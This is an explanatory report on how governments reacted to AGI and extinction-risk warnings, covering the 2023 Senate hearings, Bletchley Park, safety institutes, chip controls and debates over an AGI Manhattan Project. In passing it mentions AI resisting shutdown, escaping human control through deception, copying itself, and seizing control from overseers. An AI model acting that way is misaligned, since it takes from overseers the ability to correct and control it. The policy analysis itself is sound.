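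The Commerce Department justified the rule by saying that China could use advanced chips and supercomputers to design weapons, including nuclear ones, speed up military planning, improve autonomous weapons, and carry out surveillance that violated human rights. The rule covers AI at length but does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said in a speech that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. He was speaking to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had set up to continue the commission's work.

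The published reasons for the controls may not be the only ones. Some of the officials involved had come from CSET, a think tank whose main funder cared a great deal about very advanced AI, and they could have had it in mind without writing it into a regulation. But the American government was moving in this direction before they arrived. In 2019 it put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist and pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. CSET's people probably shaped the controls more than they caused them, by working out which machines and chips mattered and arguing for limits on China as a whole instead of on particular firms.

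The first claim in the race fear is therefore mostly wrong about the period before 2023. Officials in Beijing and Washington learned that AI was strategically valuable from a game of Go, their own scientists and defence planners, technology executives and each other's plans. The White House politely set aside the AI-risk researchers who told it about superintelligence. Those who advised on chips gained influence by talking about semiconductors and Chinese military power, and they helped one government hold back another. Someone who feared making the rivalry worse could reasonably criticise them for that, even though it had nothing to do with revealing what AGI might be worth.

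## How governments reacted to the extinction-risk warnings of 2023

The events of 2023 came closer than any before them to testing the fear that warning governments about AGI would start a race. In 2016 the White House had heard about superintelligence from a handful of researchers and turned to other matters. In 2023 the warnings came from some of the world's most cited computer scientists and from the heads of the companies building the most advanced AI, and officials could try the products themselves. If such warnings make governments race, their behaviour over the following months should show some sign of it.

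### The warnings

In late March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs would not stop quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 early signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total eventually passed 31,000. The signatories were complaining about an "out-of-control race" between companies, not between states.

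On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did professors at Chinese universities, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

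At the American Senate's first hearing, on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman's words back to him, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Even though he was quoting the warning, Blumenthal took it to be about something more familiar, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, gently pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear, according to the transcript published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

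By the second hearing, on 25 July, Blumenthal was talking about human extinction and about AI that resists being turned off. He had read the witnesses' written testimony, and the one-sentence statement had come out between the two hearings. The witnesses were Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion and warned that machines might take control. In reply, Blumenthal cited the Manhattan Project and the moon landing as proof that the country could do big things, according to a second transcript that the Senate Judiciary Committee published in 2024. He wanted the country to find a way to control AI. Blumenthal was only one senator, but he had just heard a version of the message that was supposed to set off a race, and he used the Manhattan Project as an argument for safety.

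### What governments did

The table sorts the main official responses. "Restraint" covers any measure aimed at making AI development safer, even if it slowed nobody down, and "competition" covers measures aimed at getting or staying ahead of others.

| Date in 2023 | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| April to September | British taskforce on advanced AI, with £100 million | Competition at first, then restraint |
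| 21 July | Seven AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House | Mostly restraint |
| 17 October | Tighter American chip export controls | Competition |
| 30 October | President Biden's executive order on AI | Both |
| 1–2 November | Summit and declaration at Bletchley Park | Restraint |
| November | AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States | Restraint |
| December | Political agreement on the European Union's AI Act | Mostly restraint |

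Britain is the most informative case because its government changed course. When Rishi Sunak's government announced the taskforce in April, it wanted "sovereign" British capability in the large models behind products like ChatGPT. In late May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. In June he put the taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had written an essay in the Financial Times that spring urging people to slow the race to "God-like AI". Hogarth's team turned to testing advanced models for dangerous abilities. After hearing the warnings, the government thus spent largely on safety the money it had set aside to compete, which is nearly the opposite of what people who feared a race would have expected. It did not give up on competing, though, and that autumn it tripled its planned spending on supercomputers for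 AI research to £300 million.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement in her annual address in September, and Sunak quoted it in a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit. Both credited the people who had warned them with alerting them to the danger, and neither cited the statement as a reason to build AGI first. However, von der Leyen used the same address to offer European start-ups time on public supercomputers, and Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

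In the White House commitments, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to have outsiders test their models before release, to guard unreleased models against theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The tests were to consider, among other things, whether a model could help with biological weapons or copy itself. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. Blumenthal praised the president for acting but called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable", noting that on the most serious issues the companies had promised little more than attention. The promise to guard models against theft was only partly a restraint, because it also helps a country keep its lead.

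Biden's executive order went further, because parts of it were compulsory. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than anyone was known to have used, and to hand over the results of their safety tests. The order was concerned with models that could help people make weapons or could escape human control through deception. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. A president who wanted a crash programme might well have used the same law, but Biden used it to get test results. However, the order also repeatedly described American leadership in AI as a goal. It told agencies to make it easier for foreign AI experts to move to the United States, and it sought to have cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

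The US chip export rules of 17 October 2023 closed gaps in the 2022 controls, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just within the old limits. The Commerce Department gave military reasons for the new rules, as it had in 2022. It would probably have tightened the controls even if nobody had warned of extinction.

At a summit at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The dangers they named included problems of controlling AI systems that did not do what people intended. The signatories committed themselves only to further talks. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had faced criticism for inviting China, and answered that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading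 AI powers. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with AI companies that governments should help test new models.

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in the same week. Both were government bodies whose technical staff would test advanced models and develop better tests. The Center for AI Safety's newsletters, carried on the EA Forum, reported on new institutes in Japan and Singapore in January 2024.

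The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021 and added rules for the most powerful general-purpose models during 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those rules with voluntary codes. They worried that binding rules would hold back European companies, such as the French start-up Mistral, that were trying to catch up with American ones. The rules survived in a reduced form, but remained binding. This was the closest that an argument about competition came to defeating a major safety measure that year, and the competition was mostly between allies.

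No government responded to the warnings in 2023 by starting a visible programme to build AGI. The measures governments did take restrained companies only mildly, and none made a company stop or delay a training run.

### A pause and China

People who feared a race expected officials to answer calls for caution by pointing to a rival, and several did. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, said at a hearing on military AI in April that the greater risk was to pause while competitors leapt ahead. Jason Matheny, who by then ran RAND, testified at the same hearing that an international pause would be close to impossible to verify. In May John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, rejected a pause because adversaries would not stop. Eric Schmidt, the former chair of the NSCAI, told an Australian newspaper that a pause would simply benefit China.

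The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, had already answered this concern, arguing that nobody wins by building an AI that nobody can control, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. But the same page admitted that proper oversight would take longer than six months to put in place, which weakens the second answer, since a longer pause would give a rival more time. Altman made a related complaint in the Senate, asking what would happen after six months if nobody had agreed on any rules.

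At the hearing on 16 May Senator Josh Hawley asked each witness about the pause, and none of them supported it as written. Marcus had signed the letter, but said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally". Blumenthal then warned against putting a stop to the work:

- "The world won't wait," he said, adding that adversaries were moving ahead and that scientists elsewhere would not pause.
- Marcus agreed that research had to keep pace with foreign rivals. He wanted to limit the release of untested products to a hundred million people or more.
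- Senator Cory Booker said "There will be no pause", because no body existed that could enforce one. He did not mention China.

In July Blumenthal again doubted that a pause would happen, but this time he blamed a commercial gold rush.

No government imposed the moratorium, so in one sense the argument about China succeeded every time. It is less clear that the argument was decisive, since either Booker's objection or the companies' refusal would have been enough by itself. Officials also used it to defend continuing development, which falls short of demanding a state programme. The group at West Point had reasoned in much the same way.

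The argument was less effective against milder measures. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new AI agency, Altman warned that it could slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". But Altman himself was asking for such an agency, with the power to license the most capable models. Welch had concluded that the country "absolutely" needed one, and Blumenthal came to favour one too. Congress did not create it. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (Lumiere, 2026) cites a Brennan Center for Justice count of more than 150 AI bills in the Congress that sat from 2023 to the start of 2025, none of which became law. Fear of China may have contributed to this, but Congress had also failed for years to regulate social media, as senators repeatedly noted.

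Amodei told the senators that securing the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment would keep the American lead and give the country "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies. This argument for export controls is reasonable, though it allows officials to act against China at once and put off the safety rules. Hawley took up the question of supply, asking Amodei what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, would do to AI. He concluded that the United States should separate its supply chains from China's as fast as it could.

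Two of the witnesses gave reasons against a race. Russell had visited Chinese AI institutions a month earlier and thought Americans had slightly overstated the threat from China. He said the Chinese were mostly building inferior copies of American systems, and that about 40 of the 50 start-ups honoured at an event he attended sold mainly to state security. Bengio wanted several secure laboratories, in different countries and under multilateral oversight, to research defences against rogue AI. He thought it unsafe for one country to hold that power alone, because a democracy might not stay democratic. If all scientists who warn governments did the same, their warnings would include an argument against a national race.

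### Why the test is a weak one

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before the open letter, so nobody can separate the effect of the warnings from that of the product. In his opening statement in May, Hawley said that the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". Officials also learned about AI from other sources. Blumenthal, who also sat on the Armed Services Committee, said that classified briefings on AI and national security "have abounded". Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who oversaw Biden's executive order, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI had given the president more to worry about.

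The letter and the statement described a danger to everyone, and neither explained what AGI could do for the first state to get it. Someone who fears that alerting governments would start a race could fairly object that governments had heard only the part of the message less likely to start one. The Senate witnesses did talk about enormous economic value and keeping the American lead, but nobody explained how a few months' advantage might become a decisive strategic advantage. The events of 2023 are therefore better evidence that scientists can warn governments about extinction without starting a race than that they can explain AGI's military value without starting one.

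A year may also be too short. More than two years passed between Einstein's letter to Roosevelt and the decision to expand work on the atomic bomb. Congress was slow in 2023 as well. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held three closed briefings for all senators and nine "AI Insight Forums", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. The eighth forum, in December 2023, covered "doomsday scenarios", and the ninth, on the same day, covered national security. Schumer and three colleagues published their conclusions in May 2024, and their largest request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. The forums had given senators a full account of the dangers, and their first result was a spending plan. But the senators took the figure from the NSCAI, which had proposed that spending in 2021, before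 anyone in Congress had heard much about extinction.

A small secret programme could have begun in 2023 without showing up in any of this evidence, although one large enough to build AGI would have been hard to hide.

### What became of the safety measures

The Center for AI Safety reported in a May 2024 newsletter that AI labs had failed to keep voluntary commitments to the British institute. The larger reversals came after the American election. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI. Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. They did not mention AGI or China in that passage.

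Both institutes survived under other names. In February 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security, but it kept funding research into how to control advanced AI. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By the sorting used above, it was founded for restraint but now served competition as well. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told it to assess foreign AI systems and protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules, in addition to testing models for security risks.

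The summits changed in the same way. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank on AI policy, compares the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley with its successor in Paris in February 2025, which the French hosts called the "AI Action Summit". J. D. Vance, the American vice president, said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The possible explanations she lists include new governments, other urgent business and a stronger sense of competition. The change of government seems to matter most in the American case, because both administrations had access to the same warnings but responded so differently. That makes it hard to treat either response as how governments naturally react to learning about AGI.

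### Members of Congress since 2023

The number of members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of control over AI grew slowly, from a handful in early 2023 to about 40, roughly 7% of the total, by mid-2026. Discussing the subject can mean very little, and the count does not show whether a member wants to slow AGI down or get it first.

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a survey from January 2026, found about 20 members of Congress who took AGI seriously. Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders were among those also worried about safety, while two Republicans, Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, worried only about losing a race to China. Taking AGI seriously did not depend on party. The method was rough. One AI model searched for each member's public statements and another scored them. If the list is about right, some legislators did see AGI mainly as a prize, as people who feared a race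 had predicted, but they were not the only ones who took it seriously.

Sometimes the same person expressed both worries at once. In June 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, showed his colleagues a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He called the machines a form of AGI, then immediately warned that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. Congress, 2025). The film is about people losing control of machines, whoever built them, but he drew a lesson about a foreign rival. His remarks fit the fear of a race between states better than anything the senators said in 2023.

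Several other members at that hearing heard more in the testimony than a race, even though their committee existed to deal with competition from China. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asking whether any state, "including our own", might lose control of a superintelligence. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members.

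Many legislators still have more ordinary concerns. At a 2026 roundtable described on Rep. Min's website, members asked about fake pornography, government data and AI's energy use. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a military AI might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill someone.

Calls for restraint grew bolder in 2026. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause the development of advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. His office said the proposal covered AI "at home and around the world". This at least addressed the worry that other countries would press on during an American pause, though a bill in Congress cannot bind China. A week later Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported that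 legislators who rarely spoke forcefully about AI were asking for new rules, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused that company and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly.

Congress had still passed very little. In July, Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he could not name one law with AI safeguards that the House's Republican leaders had passed that term (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026). He was "still freaked out by AI", but he still wanted to balance safeguards against innovation because of the race with China.

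## Calls for a national AGI project, 2024–2025

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI smarter than people, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the coming decade. He predicted that the American government would soon take charge of building superintelligence and argued that it should. That November a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. People who feared a race between states had worried that officials would come up with such a programme after hearing about the danger, but Aschenbrenner, who knew the danger well, argued for one himself.

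### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In *The Project*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compared leaving superintelligence to a start-up with leaving the atomic bomb to Uber. He expected the mood in Washington to become somber around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government project to be running by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

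He did not think the government had to own the AI companies. It might work with them as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or set up a joint venture with the AI labs and the big cloud companies. The labs would agree to merge more or less "voluntarily", much as they had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. Companies could sell civilian versions once the most dangerous period was over.

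Aschenbrenner expected officials to start taking AGI seriously as suddenly as they had Covid. In late February 2020 almost nobody in America took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending of more than 10% of GDP. He thought visible AI capabilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems autonomously, would cause a similar shock, and that the discovery of Chinese spies in the AI labs might do the same. He saw this pattern in the history of the atomic bomb too. Enrico Fermi waited months to get just $6,000 for his early research, but the government committed itself once most scientists believed a bomb was close.

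On this account, early warnings matter little because governments act when they see results. But Aschenbrenner also thought that if a project was inevitable, it should start early to leave time to secure the labs and prepare officials. He was deliberately encouraging the kind of government response that others in the field had feared prompting.

Aschenbrenner's main argument was about theft. A trained AI system is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file and has enough computers can run the system. He thought the labs were so badly protected that China could steal the weights and the research methods behind them, and that no private company could stop a determined state. A government could vet and monitor the staff, make them work in secure rooms and guard the data centres. He thought this reason alone was enough to justify a government project.

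The theft argument holds even if China has no AGI programme of its own, provided it has good spies and enough chips, so it is harder to dismiss than a claim about Chinese intentions. But it supports protecting the research, which a government could do while companies went on directing it. Aschenbrenner also wanted the state in charge because he thought superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in the world and a chief executive should not command it. He noted that the special governance arrangements of AI labs had "collapsed the first time they were tested".

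He also argued that a national project would be safer. Competing companies might all rush through the intelligence explosion, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to solve safety problems. Similarly, in the 2013 race model, a leader who is far enough ahead can take every precaution. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that this would be hard to apply. He imagined officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because safety tests looked ambiguous, just as they received intelligence that China had stolen the weights. He was not confident that a government would handle this competently, but thought that leaving it to start-ups was closer to "praying for the best".

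The essay contains much less information about what China was doing. Aschenbrenner speculated that the Chinese government would likely have launched "a formidable AGI effort" by the time Washington took AGI seriously. He wanted democracies to pool their work, as Churchill and Roosevelt had secretly agreed to do on the atomic bomb. They would offer other countries, including some non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects. He hoped this would weaken the incentive to race, but China would have to trust a coalition that had just made China's weapons obsolete.

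### The commission's recommendation

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects national security. In November 2024, all twelve commissioners approved the *2024 Report to Congress*, which contains 32 recommendations. They listed ten as the most important, and the first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

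The steps the commissioners proposed were less dramatic. The government would get the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that determines which orders American industry must fill first. The commissioners named no budget, leader or site. Like Aschenbrenner, they seem to have imagined something closer to a very large defence contract than to Los Alamos.

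It is also unclear what the programme was supposed to build. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive field, but added that these systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A machine that only equalled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, which describes superintelligence.

The evidence on China is in a chapter titled *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), and most of it suggests a country trying to catch up. The commission found that the United States led in advanced chips, in total computing power and in AI models:

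- More than a dozen technology insiders and engineers had told the New York Times that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI, and the chairman of Alibaba put the gap at two years or more.
- China had spent over $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014, but was unlikely to catch up on the best AI chips at scale with the technology it had.
- About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models. The head of Baidu, one of the largest, complained that there were too many and that they wasted computing power.
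- Censors required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether their models gave "safe" answers.

The commission also described a model that a Chinese government institute was building. The model was based on Xi Jinping's political philosophy and drew its answers from a fixed pool of official documents, so it was not an attempt to build superintelligence.

The chapter has better evidence for a broader rivalry. China's leaders wanted to dominate new technologies and had a history of national projects, including the one that produced their atomic bomb in 1964. The Chinese army was buying AI for drones and surveillance. But none of this is about AGI, which comes up only a handful of times in a report of nearly 800 pages, always where the commissioners recommend that the United States race to build it.

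Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, was more definite in public, telling Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". A freelance journalist who went through the report on the day it came out found nothing in it to support him. The journalist compared Helberg's claim to the missile gap and accused the commission of helping to create an arms race on thin evidence. Errors in the text also suggest that nobody who knew much about AI had checked it. The chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, a "closed model".

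The journalist did not claim to know that China was not racing. One reader objected that the mistakes about product names were irrelevant, since someone can make them and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. The same reader thought that China's leaders might have adopted a new policy in private, or might adopt one now because Americans were calling for a race. The commissioners had also received classified briefings and could put sensitive findings in a secret annex, so they may have known more than they published. Still, their public case for the largest item on their list did not establish that China was racing, which was the fact it most needed.

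### Spies and sabotage

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, made the case for security more fully. They judged that China had almost certainly penetrated all of the leading American labs, and that the stakes were too high to let this continue. They had spent a year studying how a national project might work, and warned that setting one up and securing it "wouldn't be easy".

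The Harrises had already warned the government about AI in a 2024 report commissioned by the State Department. They wrote that advanced AI could in the worst case threaten human extinction, and proposed legal limits on the computing power used to train it. They now took the prospect of a superintelligence project seriously enough to plan for it. They remained concerned about safety as well as theft, since a lab that cannot keep spies out cannot be sure that only careful people have its AI.

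### "A suicide race"

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, replied to the commission within a day. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called an AGI race "a suicide race". He argued that an AI better than people at general problem-solving could start an intelligence explosion, and that the winner would lose control of the system because nobody knew how to predict or control it. He thought the United States would be stronger if it instead built "Tool AI" for industry, medicine and defence.

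If Tegmark was right about control, it hardly matters what China was doing, because a country gains nothing from being first to lose control. Aschenbrenner would have disagreed about the odds, because he thought a competent organisation with a few months' lead might solve the problem. He also feared that a less careful country would build superintelligence anyway, and Tegmark's statement does not answer that point. Tegmark also accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable. That accusation is too strong, because the recommendation does not discuss control at all, but the omission is a serious fault in a plan to build machines that surpass the best human minds.

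At a conference in Lisbon that month, Tegmark said he believed that the US and China would step in and ensure safety standards, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024). He expected governments that understood AGI to stop the race rather than start it, as others feared they would.

Another critic thought the outcome depended on how writers described the danger. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies a theory from international relations about how people turn an issue into a matter of security. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears's work on why great powers fail to deal with threats to humanity. Governments can treat a technology as a threat to humanity or to the nation, and Aschenbrenner's account strongly favoured the second view. The critic also thought Aschenbrenner had not properly considered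 a pause and was too pessimistic about working with other countries.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman tried to refute the case for racing using its own premises. They assumed that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments would know this. They then argued that a country would have to survive three dangers in turn to win.

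The first risk is war, because a rival has good reason to attack a project that threatens to make its nuclear weapons useless before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman could think of only three ways to avoid this. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, and the case for a project would disappear. The project might stay secret, but a programme of that size would be very hard to hide. Or rivals might hold off attacking because they thought they could win the race themselves, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety work.

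Better security does not solve this problem. If spies can get in, rivals can steal the project's research and move faster. Keeping spies out leaves rivals with one less alternative to an attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Rendall and colleagues also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

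A country that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. A decisive lead probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, because rivals could see slower progress coming and catch up. But such fast improvement would leave researchers the least time to find out whether their methods of control still worked, so advocates who are more confident that the lead would be decisive should also be more worried about an accident.

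Finally, even if a government kept control of the AI, its country might stop being a democracy. An AI that could defeat any foreign army would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their own country. Aschenbrenner had used this danger to argue against private companies, saying that their chief executives might be able to overthrow the government. He trusted the state more because its checks on power, such as generals refusing illegal orders, had lasted for centuries. Katzke and Futerman reply that the operators of an obedient superintelligence would not need the generals, so somebody would have to design it to refuse illegal orders too. Working out how to do that takes time and public debate, and a secret crash programme would allow little of either.

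They concluded that states are in a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. So it should hold back if

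10p > 1 + p, which simplifies to p > 1/9.

A country would need to see only slightly more than an 11% chance that the other side would show restraint. An agreement could therefore work even if inspections were far from perfect.

But these numbers are only an example, and the conclusion depends mostly on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If a country expected 12 instead, it would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. A government might see the contest that way if it was sure that it could control its AI and that nobody would dare to attack it. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a country would choose to go ahead. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that their own superintelligence escapes control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. If they think the two outcomes are equally bad,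 building it looks safer to them. Katzke and Futerman propose lowering the 20% through an agreement that each side can check.

Katzke and Futerman were much more optimistic about inspections than Shulman and Armstrong had been in 2011, because by 2024 the most advanced systems needed enormous data centres, which satellites can see. They also thought inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from most civilian AI. They admitted that this might change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computing power.

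### Deterrence instead of a monopoly

In March 2025 a similar warning came from people who took competition seriously. Eric Schmidt, the former chair of the NSCAI, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, reported their view that treating AI like the Manhattan Project could backfire.

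Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected rivals to stop any country that tried to get a monopoly on superintelligence. Rivals might begin by spying on the project, then secretly sabotage its training runs with cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres. The three called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought the threat of sabotage could keep the peace if every side knew about it. They also argued that the United States should keep competing in chips and military AI, and help keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

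Katzke and Futerman thought the risk of attack was a reason to negotiate a ban. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agreed with them about how rivals would respond, but wanted to rely on the risk of attack as a deterrent. Under that policy, a country could strike too early or too late unless it knows how far its rival has got and both agree on what would justify an attack. David Abecassis of MIRI published a list of changes the plan would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

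Neither paper predicts exactly the race that the earlier researchers feared, in which one state's programme leads another to start its own. A state that can sabotage a rival's project may not need to copy it. Sabotage might be better for safety than a race, since it would slow the leader down, but it could also start a war.

### Where the idea came from

Much of the case for a national project came from writing about AI risk. Shulman and Armstrong had described an "AI Manhattan Project" as a warning, but Aschenbrenner proposed carrying one out. In his introduction, he thanked Shulman and Karnofsky, among others, for formative discussions. Karnofsky had been wary of publicising such ideas.

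After Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, company leaders helped spread its framing of AI as a contest between democracy and dictatorship. Sam Altman wrote in the Washington Post in July 2024 that a democratic vision for AI had to prevail over an authoritarian one. In October Dario Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He imagined an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and America had no equal. Katzke and Futerman point out that such language gives China and Russia a clear reason to feel threatened.

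The commissioners came from China policy, where people had been talking about a technology race for years without mentioning AGI. They cite no source for their recommendation, so its origin is uncertain. In February 2024, four months before Aschenbrenner published, they held the hearing behind their technology chapter, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), with an opening statement by Helberg. The chapter's discussion of AI does not return to AGI after the recommendation. The Harrises wrote that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that the idea "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner. His essay is therefore a likely source, directly or through people who had read it.

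It reached people close to power, including Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka, who shared it online. One participant in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, a forum discussion of the commission's recommendation, thought her sharing it might matter more than anything the commission had done.

If the commissioners did take the idea from Aschenbrenner, they left out his concern about safety. He devoted a section to it and described an AI that might try to seize control from its human overseers. The commissioners asked for speed, money and priority, and their recommendation does not mention any danger from AGI itself. People who feared a race predicted that officials would hear about AGI's benefits and ignore its dangers, and this is the clearest case so far. But the commission only gives advice, and its mandate concerned China.

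Belfield had predicted in 2022 that AI-risk experts might come to believe in an "AGI gap" and call for a national sprint. Aschenbrenner fits this prediction well, including its details of an American-led project with close allies and the fear of a Chinese one. Neither he nor the commissioners followed Belfield's advice to find out first whether the rival was really sprinting. However, Aschenbrenner's project would have cost far more than the sprint Belfield imagined, and not all AI-risk experts changed their minds. Tegmark and Hendrycks, who had been warning about AI for years, were among the project's most prominent opponents.

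### The recommendation in Congress

The commission can only advise. Congress would have had to create the programme by law and fund it, and by the end of 2025 it had done neither. The White House came closer in November 2025, when President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order to apply AI to scientific research.

By March 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had shifted its attention. Its working paper *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the definition of AGI from 2024 but is mainly about AI in Chinese factories. Chinese companies were releasing models that anyone could download and adapt, and that needed less computing power to use. Manufacturers that used them collected data that foreign competitors did not have. *Two Loops* warns that China could build a lasting advantage in this way even if American controls kept it from training the most powerful models.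 Reaching AGI first would do little to counter that advantage unless AGI arrived soon enough to make it irrelevant.

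## What the United States government has done, 2024–2026

By December 2026 the United States government had offered AI companies land, quicker permits, contracts and diplomatic help. It had not visibly started the kind of state programme to build AGI that people who fear a race predict.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how the government could centralize AGI development in a single project under its direct control, perhaps without buying any company. Under the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to get safety test results, a president can make firms accept defence contracts and can control who gets essential supplies. If one project took most of the advanced computing power, nobody else could train a leading model. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the act may not allow this without approval from Congress or the courts. In February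 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, but that dispute was about the company's limits on military uses of its AI.

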